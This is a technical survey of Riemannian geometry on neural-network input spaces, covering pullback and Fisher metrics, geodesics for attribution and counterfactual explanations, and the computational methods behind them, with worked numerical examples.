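# Riemannian geometry of a neural network's input space: metrics, curves and geodesics for explanation

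## Distances, curves and the explanations built on them

Riemannian geometry is the mathematics of spaces where the length of a step depends on its starting point and direction. On a globe, for example, one degree of longitude covers about 111 kilometres at the equator and almost nothing near a pole. Machine learning researchers apply this geometry to the inputs of neural networks. They count a small change to an image as long if it alters what a network computes, and as short if it does not. Adding up these lengths gives the length of a whole route from one image to another. Researchers use the shortest routes to explain predictions, either by dividing the credit for a prediction among the pixels or by showing how an image would have to change to get a different label.

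The usual way to compare two images is pixel by pixel. An image's brightness values, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so it is a point with 150,528 coordinates, and the set of all possible points is the network's input space. Euclidean distance in this space is the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. It is easy to compute, but it does not depend on the network.

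If brightness runs from 0 to 1, moving each of the 150,528 coordinates up or down by 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, moves the point by √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52. Turning one pixel from black to white moves it by √3 ≈ 1.73. The Euclidean distances are therefore about the same for a barely visible change to the whole image and a single white dot. The distance is also 1.52 whichever coordinates go up or down, although the network's output can depend heavily on that choice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose the change that maximised the network's error, and a hardly perceptible perturbation made the network misclassify an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that comes from a real one by a small, deliberately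 crafted change and gets a wrong output.

Pixel distance can also be large between images that share a label. In *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, Benfenati and Marta (2022) point out that the Euclidean distance between MNIST images, which are handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, carries little information about their content. Two fives in different handwriting can lie far apart, even though every reader and any decent classifier would label both as fives.

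### Measuring a step, then a curve

A metric assigns lengths to small steps. At each input x it gives a symmetric matrix G(x), and a small step v from x has squared length vᵀG(x)v. If G(x) is the identity matrix everywhere, this is Euclidean length. A larger diagonal entry makes steps along that coordinate longer. The off-diagonal entries let the length depend on how coordinates change together, so brightening two pixels at once may be a longer step than changing the same two in opposite directions. The definition of a Riemannian metric also requires that G(x) vary smoothly with x and give every nonzero step a positive length. Metrics taken from networks often fail the second requirement, and geometers call such metrics degenerate.

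A curve γ is a route with a timetable: at time t, between 0 and 1, it has reached the point γ(t) and is moving with velocity γ′(t). To get its length, cut it into many short steps, measure each one with the metric that holds at that spot, and add up. In the limit the sum becomes an integral:

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √( γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt

The distance between two inputs is the smallest length that a curve between them can have. (Strictly it is the greatest lower bound, because a shortest curve need not exist.)

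A simple example in the plane shows how a metric can make a detour shorter than a straight line. Suppose steps count ten times their ordinary length inside the strip where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between −0.5 and 0.5, and have their ordinary length everywhere else. Since the metric gives squared lengths, G is 100 times the identity inside the strip and the identity outside. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) spends 0.8 outside the strip and 0.2 inside it, so its length is 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8. The detour goes up to the corner (0.4, 0.5), along the top edge to (0.6, 0.5), and down to (1, 0), with the edge counted as outside the strip. Its two slanted pieces are √(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.64 each and the edge adds 0.2, for a total of about 1.48. The detour is 48 per cent longer than the straight line in ordinary length, but little more than half as long under the metric. No curve is shorter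 under the metric, because crossing the full width of the strip adds at least 2.0, and cutting a corner adds more length inside the strip than it removes outside.

A geodesic is a curve that is locally the shortest, meaning that every sufficiently short piece of it is the shortest connection between that piece's own ends. The detour over the top is a geodesic, and so is its mirror image underneath, which has the same length. Less obviously, the straight line is one too. Nudging it up or down a little only makes it longer, so a computer that started from the straight line and looked for small improvements would stop there, at 2.8, and never find the 1.48. (The strip breaks the smoothness condition at its border. A narrow ramp in place of the jump would repair this and barely change the numbers.)

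The strip is a simplified picture of a decision boundary, where a classifier's preferred label switches. Salek and Enguehard (2025) note in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* that a well-trained classifier's output tends to plateau once the classifier is confident, so it changes steeply only near the boundary. The strip makes the method look better than it would with a complete boundary, because the strip has ends and a curve can go around them. When a boundary completely separates two inputs, every curve between them has to cross it, and the metric can only influence where and how.

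For computation, most methods replace length by the energy of the curve, which is half the integral of its squared speed:

E(γ) = ½ ∫₀¹ γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt

The length of a route does not depend on how fast a point moves along each part of it, so infinitely many parametrisations of the shortest route have the same length. Energy distinguishes between them because L² ≤ 2E, with equality only when the speed under the metric is constant. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to search for geodesics by minimising energy. In the strip example, a point that moves along the straight line at an even pace as seen on paper has energy ½ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100) = 10.4. If it slows down inside the strip so that its speed under the metric is 2.8 throughout, the energy drops to ½ × 2.8² = 3.92. The detour at constant speed has an energy of about 1.10.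 Benfenati and Marta leave out the factor ½, which changes the energy values but not the curves that minimise them.

### Where the matrix comes from

Nobody chooses G by hand for real images, since a matrix with 150,528 rows and as many columns has about 23 billion entries. The standard construction borrows a metric from somewhere else. It needs the Jacobian of the network, the matrix J of partial derivatives whose entry in row i and column j says how fast output i changes when input coordinate j changes. For a small step v, the product Jv is approximately the resulting change in the outputs. The pullback metric gives the step v the length of that change. If the output space has a metric M of its own, the squared length of Jv is (Jv)ᵀM(Jv), which is vᵀ(JᵀMJ)v, and so

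G = JᵀMJ

For the toy network f(x, y) = (2x, x + y), with M the identity, the Jacobian J has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the pullback metric G = JᵀJ has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1). A step of 0.1 in x changes the outputs by 0.2 and 0.1, so its squared length is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, which equals the 5 × 0.1² given by G. A step of 0.1 in y changes only the second output and has squared length 0.01. The two steps have the same Euclidean length in input space, but under the pullback metric the step in x is √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long. Because this network is linear, J and G are the same at every input, whereas in a real network both change from one input to the next.

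The metric can be pulled back from any hidden layer as well as from the final predictions, and pulling back through several layers one at a time gives the same metric as pulling back through all of them at once. Benfenati and Marta prove that a curve's length in the input space, measured with the pullback metric, equals the length of the curve it maps to in the output space. So when M is the identity, no path between two images can be shorter than the straight line between their outputs. Often no path is that short, because, as Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015) explain in *Geodesics of learned representations*, the points on that straight line are lists of hidden-layer values, and there may be no image that produces them.

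The idea predates deep learning. Around the turn of the century, Amari and Wu proposed improving support vector machines (an earlier family of classifiers) by stretching the input space near the decision boundary. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) trace their version to that proposal in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*. Hénaff and Simoncelli applied the idea to image networks, observing that a representation deforms the input space, bringing some images closer together and spreading others apart. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (2024) also carries geometry from the output space back to the input space, to study how a network groups its inputs.

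### Generators and the data manifold

Nearly every point in the 150,528-dimensional input space is an image that looks like static. Researchers therefore assume that realistic images lie near a curved set of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Benfenati and Marta illustrate how this affects distance with a horseshoe-shaped surface, whose two tips are close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. A straight line between two photographs leaves the data manifold, and its midpoint shows both photographs superimposed at half strength.

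Nobody has an equation for the data manifold, so methods approximate it with the images that a generator can produce. A generator is a trained map g from a small latent space to images. Common choices are the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and StyleGAN, a network that learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A generator also has a Jacobian, so a metric on images can be pulled back through it to the latent space. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) observes that the latent space gives a distorted view of the input space. Two latent steps of the same size can change the image by very different amounts, and the pullback metric corrects for this. A method can then look for a geodesic in the latent space and decode each point on it into an image.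 How realistic these images are depends on the generator, which may have learned the data badly, especially where there were few examples.

### What the explanations look like

The simplest use of the geometry stays at one input and needs no curve. Among all small steps of equal Euclidean size, the longest and shortest under G lie along its eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For the toy matrix above, these directions are roughly (1, 0.24) and (−0.24, 1), with squared lengths of 5.24 and 0.76 per unit step. They show which changes the network responds to near that input and which it nearly ignores. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) uses such directions to predict the most and least visible changes to an image. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026), which works with a network's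 internal features instead of pixels, stresses that the matrix describes only infinitesimal changes and does not relate two points far apart.

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. Path methods compute these scores along a curve from a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, to the input being explained. At each small step, they multiply the change in each coordinate by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that coordinate, then sum the products for each coordinate over the whole curve. The scores always add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but how they are divided among the features depends on the curve. For example, if F(x, y) = xy, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the straight line used by Integrated Gradients gives x and y ½ each. A path that goes first to (1, 0)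 and then to (1, 1) gives x a score of 0 and y a score of 1, because y is zero while x changes and the output stays constant. A path method therefore needs a principled choice of curve, and a geodesic is one candidate.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different prediction. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, phrase the underlying question as how to transform an input so that the prediction changes as efficiently as possible while the input keeps its identity. The usual recipe, which goes back to work by Wachter and others in 2017, looks for an image x that minimises

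r(x*, x) + λ ℓ(f(x), y′)

where x* is the original, r measures how far x has moved from it, ℓ penalises any prediction other than the desired label y′, and λ sets the balance. Someone who wants an adversarial example can minimise exactly the same expression. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that the choice of r decides which of the two comes out: a measure that makes faint changes spread over all the pixels cheap will tend to produce adversarial examples. They report a disagreement on this point. Browne and Swift hold that no distance can draw the line, because only the human meaning of a change separates an explanation from an attack. Zaher and colleagues reply that a suitable metric on the data manifold can draw it, provided the search is guided properly.

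### Model, data or both

The mathematics does not determine which metric to use. *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems* (2026) notes that a given network has no unique Riemannian structure. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which deals with hidden activations, makes the more useful point that the pullback replaces designing a metric with choosing a target space whose geometry one already trusts. For explanations of image classifiers, the choice is mostly between the model being explained and a model of the data.

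Salek and Enguehard take the metric from the Jacobian of the classifier itself, so a short curve is one along which the classifier's output changes no more than necessary. Such a curve reflects the classifier's behavior, but nothing in the metric keeps the images along it realistic. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher and colleagues instead take the metric from a VAE. Their geodesics run through images that the decoder can produce, but the classifier does not affect the route; its gradients are used only afterwards, to compute the scores. Pegios and colleagues combine the two approaches. They pull the geometry of the classifier's last hidden layer back to the images and from there through the decoder to the latent space, so a short curve passes through images the decoder can produce and the classifier's internal representation changes little along it.

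The combination may not be the best choice. Zaher and colleagues (2026) object that a metric from an ordinary classifier inherits that classifier's weakness to adversarial examples, so they take theirs from separate networks trained to resist them. This seems right for producing convincing counterfactual images, but less clearly right for finding out what a classifier with this weakness responds to, because the explanation ought to show the weakness too.

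The same debate arose some years earlier over Shapley values, a way of scoring features that comes from game theory. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) concluded that the right choice depends on the application, and contrasted credit risk with biological discovery. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) adds that an explanation can be true to the model only if the person making it has access to the model. Computing a metric from the classifier's Jacobian requires access to derivatives as well as predictions. An outside auditor who can only submit images and see labels can still fit a generator to public data and use its metric, but the resulting curves will describe the data, not the classifier.

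## Choosing a metric and computing it

Nearly every metric for explaining an image classifier has the form G = JᵀMJ, so choosing one means choosing which function's Jacobian J to use and which matrix M to measure changes in its output with. These choices determine how far apart two images are. They also limit the rank of G, which is the number of independent directions in which a small step has a nonzero length. J has one row per output, so the rank cannot exceed the number of outputs. Benfenati and Marta conclude that the pullback metric is always degenerate when the input space has more dimensions than the output space. It is therefore degenerate for an image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

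### Metrics taken from the prediction

The simplest choice uses a single score f(x), such as the logit of one class. (Logits are the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.) The Jacobian of f is its gradient written as a row, ∇fᵀ, so the metric is G = ∇f∇fᵀ, which has rank 1. A step v has squared length (∇f·v)², and the length of a curve is the total amount by which f rises and falls along it. Two images are therefore far apart if their scores differ a lot, and at distance zero if some curve joins them without changing the score, however different they look.

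The Fisher metric uses all the class probabilities. A classifier with C classes computes logits z₁ to z_C and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k). If J is the Jacobian of the logits, p the column of probabilities and diag(p) the matrix with p on its diagonal, the metric is

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Two images are far apart under this metric when the classifier assigns them different probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so the matrix in the middle gives that change zero length and has rank C − 1. G therefore has rank at most C − 1. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at most 999 of the 150,528 independent directions in input space, or 0.66 per cent, have nonzero length.

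The formula comes from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence of q from p is Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c), in units called nats if the logarithm is natural. Suppose a step changes logit c by δ_c. Putting the softmax formula into the divergence gives

KL = log(Σ p_c exp(δ_c)) − Σ p_c δ_c

Expand the exponential and the logarithm to second order. The first-order terms cancel, leaving

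KL ≈ ½ (Σ p_c δ_c² − (Σ p_c δ_c)²)

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes when each class has its predicted probability as its weight. In matrix form it is δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ. For a small step δ ≈ Jv, and so

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + v)) ≈ ½ vᵀGv

The squared Fisher length of a small step is therefore twice the divergence it causes. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) states the same relation for families of distributions in general. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) writes the divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, which makes no difference at second order.

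An example network has two inputs, x and y, and three classes with logits (2x, y, 0). At x ≈ 0.347 and y = 0, the probabilities are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The rows of J are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the formula gives G the rows (1, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.1875). The eigenvalues of G are about 1.071 and 0.117. The top eigenvector is roughly (0.96, −0.27), so a step along it raises the first logit and lowers the second. A step of 0.1 in this direction gives a divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 1.071 ≈ 0.0054 nats (the exact value is 0.0053), compared with 0.0006 for an equal step along the other eigenvector. For a step of 1 along the top eigenvector, the approximation gives 0.54 and the true divergence is 0.46, so the approximation is 17 per cent too high. If the network had a third input that did not affect the logits, J would gain a column of zeros and G would gain an eigenvalue of 0.

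Martino and Tschiatschek also use a cheaper version that merges all classes except the target class t into one. It has rank 1:

G = p_t(1 − p_t) ∇s∇sᵀ

where s is the log-odds of the target class against all the others together. In the example, with the first class as the target, this matrix has rows (1, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.0625). Only the last entry differs from the full Fisher metric, by 0.125. That is the part of a step in y that moves probability between the second and third classes, which the merged version cannot register.

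The Fisher metric has a weakness where a classifier is certain. At x ≈ 3.45 and y = 0, the example network gives probabilities of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), and the top eigenvalue of G is 0.0085, about 126 times smaller than before. The logits respond to the inputs exactly as they did, but the probabilities hardly move. On the space of probabilities the Fisher distance between p and q is 2 arccos(Σ √(p_c q_c)), which never exceeds π. (Arvanitidis and colleagues leave out the factor 2, which rescales all distances alike.)

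Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, call the Fisher choice troublesome because of neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to map all examples of a class to nearly the same internal representation. They name Euclidean distance between logits as the other common option. This makes M the identity and G = JᵀJ, which in the example has 4 and 1 on the diagonal at every input, so it never shrinks toward zero. However, adding the same constant to every logit counts as movement under this metric, even though the prediction stays the same.

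### What Chentsov's theorem settles

Martino and Tschiatschek present the Fisher metric as canonical rather than something to tune. Arvanitidis and colleagues, who use the same metric, call it a modelling decision. The descriptions are compatible because the theorem behind the first applies only to probability distributions, not to images.

The Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only metric that is defined on all models with finitely many possible outcomes and is invariant under all sufficient statistics. This is the original version of Chentsov's theorem, as stated in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017). A sufficient statistic summarizes the outcome without losing information about which distribution in the model produced it. Invariance means that such a summary leaves Fisher lengths unchanged (*Information geometry and sufficient statistics*, 2012).

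One possible reason to choose the Fisher metric is that splitting a class at random doesn't change the length of a step. The squared Fisher length is the sum over classes of (change in p_c)² / p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. Suppose "dog" has probability 0.5 and a step raises it by 0.1. The class contributes 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02. If we split it into "dog, heads" and "dog, tails" by tossing a fair coin unrelated to the image, each half has probability 0.25 and rises by 0.05, so together they still contribute 2 × 0.05² / 0.25 = 0.02. With plain squared differences of probabilities, the same split would reduce the contribution from 0.01 to 0.005.

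The theorem therefore determines how to measure a small change in label probabilities, up to an overall scale. It does not settle whether label probabilities are the right thing to measure, or which labels to use. Merging 100 dog breeds into one class discards information, so it is not a sufficient statistic, and the Fisher metrics for the fine and coarse labels differ. The theorem also does not require the probabilities to be well calibrated, and poor calibration distorts the metric. Doubling all the logits of the example network never changes the top class, but it raises the first entry of G from 1 to 3.56 at the same input.

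Dowty's *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) notes that Chentsov defined the metric only where all probabilities are positive. Softmax outputs satisfy this in exact arithmetic, though a computer may round very small ones to zero. The paper also points out that later extensions to continuous outcomes do not rule out a different natural metric on an individual model. Its own version weakens the invariance requirements and covers exponential families, which include the distributions over a fixed set of labels. This is a stronger result for statistics, but it still does not cover the step from probabilities back to pixels.

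### Hidden layers, robust networks and generators

The metric of a hidden layer h is G = J_hᵀJ_h. Two images are far apart if they produce different activations in that layer, whether or not the difference affects later layers. The rank can be much higher than for the outputs. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the last hidden layer has 2,048 units. The first convolutional layer has 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816, more than the number of coordinates in the image, so its metric can be non-degenerate, which requires every nonzero step to change at least one activation. When the metric is degenerate, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues treat all inputs at distance zero from each other as a single point, and the space of these merged points has a proper Riemannian metric.

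Hidden-layer lengths depend partly on the choice of weights, even among weights that compute the same function. A ReLU unit passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then keeps the network's function the same, but the unit still contributes 100 times as much to the squared length of every step. The gradient and Fisher metrics do not change, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

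The choice of output metric sometimes matters little in practice. Bond and colleagues compared two output metrics for a network that estimates a camera's position and orientation, one Euclidean and one adapted to the geometry of rotations. They ranked the parts of the internal feature map by importance under each metric, and the rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.995). The output had only nine numbers, though, so this is weak evidence about layers with thousands of units.

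Zaher and colleagues combine several layers of a separate network that someone has trained to resist adversarial examples. If J_k is the Jacobian of layer k, their metric is

G = Σ w_k J_kᵀJ_k, with w_k = 1/N_k

where N_k is the number of units in the layer. The weights stop the largest layer from dominating. If every unit in layers of 802,816 and 2,048 units changed by 0.01, the unweighted sums of squares would be about 80 and 0.2, whereas the weighted ones are both 0.0001. Two images are far apart if the robust network represents them differently at several depths. Zaher and colleagues argue that such features follow human perception more closely than pixels or ordinary classifier features do, and they use the metric to search for counterfactual images.

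They also say the metric penalises brittle directions, but this is doubtful for a single small step. A robust network barely responds to faint adversarial noise, so the formula gives that step a short length instead of penalising it. Something other than the metric must be at least partly responsible for keeping their search away from adversarial examples, for instance a generator that cannot easily produce the noise.

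A generator g with d latent coordinates gives the metric J_gᵀJ_g on its latent space. Two codes are far apart if they decode to images with different pixels. The construction also works with any other metric G_X on images in place of pixel distance:

G = J_gᵀ G_X J_g

With the Fisher metric as G_X, for example, two codes are far apart if the classifier assigns different probabilities to the images they produce. G is only d by d, so for StyleGAN2, which has 512 latent coordinates, it has 262,144 entries and fits easily in memory. It may also have full rank, since that requires a rank of only 512 and the Fisher metric of an ImageNet classifier can have rank up to 999. With a ten-class classifier, the rank is at most 9, so G is degenerate. The drawback of using a generator is that the metric does not apply to images outside the generator's range, which can include the image to be explained.

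### Where these metrics came from

The idea of carrying a metric backwards through a network was first applied to weights. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) uses a metric on the outputs, notably the Fisher metric, to define metrics on the network's parameters. Two papers applied the idea to inputs in 2017. One, by Hauser and Ray, set out formal principles of Riemannian geometry for deep networks but, as Zavatone-Veth and colleagues remark, did not characterise how training shapes that geometry.

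Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, had a practical reason to pull the Fisher metric back to pixels. They had trained networks on MNIST digits with most units pushed to the extremes of their range, and wanted to know why these networks resisted attacks. Their analysis found that an image could move a long way in pixel space without moving far in the space of class probabilities. (Their text treats a common rescaling of the logits as irrelevant. Softmax is in fact unaffected by a common shift, while rescaling changes the probabilities.)

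Work on attacks and defences continued to use the approach for some years. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) starts from the quadratic approximation to the divergence and retrains networks to keep the largest eigenvalue small. *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (2022) warns that its Fisher matrix contains derivatives with respect to the input, whereas the usual one, used by Fisher and Amari, contains derivatives with respect to the parameters.

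Earlier geometric methods for VAEs relied on decoders with Gaussian outputs, which do not suit categorical or count data. Arvanitidis and colleagues instead treated the decoder as a map from latent codes to probability distributions and pulled the Fisher metric back to the latent space. Their method works for any type of output distribution whose KL divergence is differentiable.

### Working with G without storing it

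At four bytes per entry, G for a 224 by 224 colour image would take up about 91 gigabytes, and it would be valid at that one image only. Fortunately most methods never need the matrix itself, only its product with some vector v. Automatic differentiation, the software that also computes gradients during training, supplies the two operations for this. A Jacobian-vector product takes a step v in input space and returns Jv, the resulting change in the outputs, for roughly the cost of running the network once. A vector-Jacobian product takes a list u of weights on the outputs and returns Jᵀu, for roughly the cost of a backward pass. For the Fisher metric, Martino and Tschiatschek chain them together:

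Gv = Jᵀ(S(Jv)), with S = diag(p) − ppᵀ

There is no need to build S as a matrix either, because entry c of Su is p_c u_c − p_c ū, where ū = Σ_k p_k u_k is the weighted average of u. In the example network, v = (1, 0) gives Jv = (2, 0, 0). The weighted average is 1, so SJv = (1, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) = (0.5, −0.25, −0.25). Multiplying by Jᵀ gives (1, −0.25), the first column of G.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvector by repeating the product. Starting from (1, 0), three multiplications give about (1.137, −0.321). The ratio of the second entry to the first is −0.283, which matches the true eigenvector to three decimals. Convergence is fast here because the second eigenvalue is a ninth of the first. Bond and colleagues use a version that finds 20 directions at once. Finding these directions and estimating how much they miss takes about 140 pairs of products. Networks whose eigenvalues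 fall off slowly need about 15 rounds of iteration instead of 2.

Keeping only the leading directions of G can discard much of the total sensitivity, so anyone who truncates G should measure the loss. Bond and colleagues measured how much of the total 20 directions capture. For the camera network it is practically all, because nine outputs allow at most nine directions. In the other cases the share ranged from about 97 per cent for the depth-estimating network Depth Anything V2 to 33 per cent for the summary vector of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. These measurements concern internal features, not pixels, but there is no reason to expect that the leading directions would always capture more of a pixel metric.

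We can also compute all the nonzero eigenvalues of G when C is moderate. Let B be the matrix whose row c is √p_c ∇log p_c. Then G = BᵀB, and the C by C matrix BBᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues. If u is an eigenvector of BBᵀ with a nonzero eigenvalue, then Bᵀu is an eigenvector of G with the same eigenvalue. For the example network, BBᵀ is a 3 by 3 matrix with eigenvalues 1.071, 0.117 and 0. For an ImageNet classifier, B takes 1,000 backward passes and about 0.6 gigabytes of memory for each image, which is manageable for a few images but tedious for thousands.

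Some methods need the reverse operation. They have a gradient g and want the step v that solves (G + εI)v = g, where the small number ε makes the matrix invertible. Conjugate gradients is an iterative method that solves such equations with products alone. Each iteration improves the solution, and in exact arithmetic it finishes after at most one more iteration than the rank of G. Users normally stop much earlier. Alternatively, the Woodbury identity from linear algebra expresses the solution through B:

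v = (1/ε) (g − Bᵀ(εI + BBᵀ)⁻¹Bg)

so the only matrix to invert has C rows. *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems* applies this identity to network weights and counts on the order of nC² + C³ operations instead of n³. With n = 150,528 inputs and C = 1,000 the saving is a factor of roughly 22,000. For a metric of rank 1 the matrix to invert shrinks to a single number.

Computing these products over a whole path still takes time. Martino and Tschiatschek timed their attribution method against Integrated Gradients with 300 steps, on 64 ImageNet images and one Nvidia H100 processor. Their method took 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18, compared with 2.9 for Integrated Gradients, and 319 seconds on ResNet-152, compared with 15. Across six networks, it was 4.7 to 22.3 times slower. This is partly because their method has to finish each step before starting the next, whereas Integrated Gradients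 can evaluate many points on its straight line at once.

Finite differences approximate Jv without computing derivatives. The method runs the network at x and at x + hv for a small number h, subtracts the first output from the second, and divides by h. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) builds the Jacobian of a decoder this way, one latent coordinate at a time, and reports that it is faster than automatic differentiation. Going one coordinate at a time is impractical for an image with 150,528 pixel values. But an outside auditor who sees predicted probabilities, and not just labels, can estimate the Fisher length of a particular step from two queries, by computing the divergence between the two predictions and taking the square root of twice its value. The step must be large enough that rounding in the reported probabilities doesn't obscure the difference,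 and small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold.

### Damping, input scale and kinks

Adding εI to G, which practitioners call damping, gives every nonzero step a positive length. The eigenvectors stay the same and each eigenvalue rises by ε. For the example network that ignores its third input, the damped metric with ε = 0.01 has eigenvalues of about 1.081, 0.127 and 0.01. The squared length of a step becomes its squared length under G plus ε times its squared Euclidean length, so damping reintroduces the pixel distance that the metric was supposed to replace.

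Damping can account for most of a step's squared length even when ε is small. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction has on average at most 0.66 per cent of its squared length in the 999 or fewer directions where an ImageNet classifier's Fisher metric is nonzero. Suppose ε is one per cent of the top eigenvalue. The network then contributes on average at most 0.0066 times the top eigenvalue to the squared length of a random unit step, while damping contributes 0.01 times, or at least 60 per cent of the total. Along the top eigenvector, damping adds only one per cent to the squared length.

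The right ε also depends on the units of the input. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, each derivative shrinks by a factor of 255 and the entries of G by 255² = 65,025. Without damping, lengths stay the same because the steps grow by a factor of 255. With damping, ε must also shrink by a factor of 65,025, or it will dominate G. A published value of ε is therefore useful only if the preprocessing is known, and stating it as a fraction of the top eigenvalue is safer. Martino and Tschiatschek list dependence on the input representation as a limitation of their method. In their tests, varying the damping only weakly affected the score they used for tuning, and the effects differed between networks.

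ReLU units cause a different difficulty. They divide the input space into regions, and inside each region the logits of a plain ReLU network are linear functions of the input, so JᵀJ is constant within a region but can jump at the border. For the small layer h(x, y) = (ReLU(x), y), G is the identity where x is positive. Where x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and horizontal steps have length zero. The rank of G therefore drops from 2 to 1 as x goes from positive to negative, and the derivative of h does not exist at x = 0. The Fisher metric can jump in the same way, but it also varies inside a region because the probabilities do.

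*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) handles this by working region by region, and even uses the jumps to detect the borders. The problem points form a set of measure zero, so an input drawn at random almost never lands on one, and measuring a step at one image is safe in practice. But long curves cross many borders, where formulas that need derivatives of G, such as the standard differential equation for geodesics, fail. The theory of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues requires activation functions with at least three continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation makes the theory applicable, but the network being explained is then slightly different.

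| Metric | What it needs | What it ignores | When to prefer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient of one score, ∇f∇fᵀ | One gradient at each input | Every change that leaves the score the same | The question concerns a single class or score, or computing time is short |
| Fisher, Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J | Derivatives of the logits; for single steps, predicted probabilities are enough | Changes that leave all probabilities the same; nearly everything where the classifier is certain | The whole prediction matters and the input is not deep inside one class |
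| Euclidean on logits, JᵀJ | Derivatives of the logits | Changes that leave all logits the same | The classifier is so certain that the Fisher metric is almost flat |
| Hidden layer, J_hᵀJ_h | Access to the network's internal activations | Changes that the layer does not register | The question concerns what the network represents at a given depth |
| Robust network, Σ w_k J_kᵀJ_k | A second network trained to resist adversarial examples | Sensitivities that only the explained classifier has | The aim is a convincing changed image, more than a diagnosis of the classifier |
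| Generator, J_gᵀJ_g | A generator and a latent code for the image | The classifier, and all images the generator cannot produce | Every image along a curve should look realistic |
| Generator combined with another metric, J_gᵀG_X J_g | A generator plus whatever the other metric needs | Images the generator cannot produce, and whatever the other metric ignores | Images should look realistic and the classifier's response should affect the route |

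## Directions that change the prediction and directions that do not

The eigenvalues of the metric at an image rank its eigenvectors by how strongly the network responds to a small change along each one. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the kernel, which for an ImageNet classifier's Fisher metric contains all but at most 999 of the 150,528 input dimensions. A small step in the kernel does not change the predicted probabilities to first order. Both the leading eigenvectors and the kernel can serve as explanations without a second image or a baseline.

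### The most sensitive directions

If the metric comes from a single score, its only sensitive direction is the gradient, which practitioners have long displayed as a saliency map, so the eigenvectors add little. They are more informative when there are several outputs. In the three-class example with probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), a step along the second eigenvector, (0.27, 0.96), moves probability from the third class to the second and barely changes the first. A saliency map for the first class would miss that direction almost completely. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so v and −v are equally valid, but one may raise the class that the other lowers. A Jacobian-vector product shows which classes each direction raises or lowers.

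The ranking also depends on which steps count as equally large. The toy matrix with rows (5, 1) and (1, 1) has a top eigenvector of roughly (1, 0.24), so x matters most. If y is measured in units ten times as large, the rows become (5, 10) and (10, 100), and the top eigenvector becomes roughly (0.10, 0.99), almost entirely y, even though the network is the same. This is a minor problem for images because all pixels share a unit, but for a table with age in years and income in dollars, the "most sensitive direction" may mostly reflect the choice of units.

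In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli tested distortions along eigenvectors on people. They treated a network as a model of human vision and assumed the same amount of random noise in every unit, which makes the metric JᵀJ. The smallest visible amount of a distortion along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ should then be proportional to 1/√λ. If the largest eigenvalue is 10,000 times the smallest, people should need 100 times as much of the least visible distortion as of the most visible one before they notice it.

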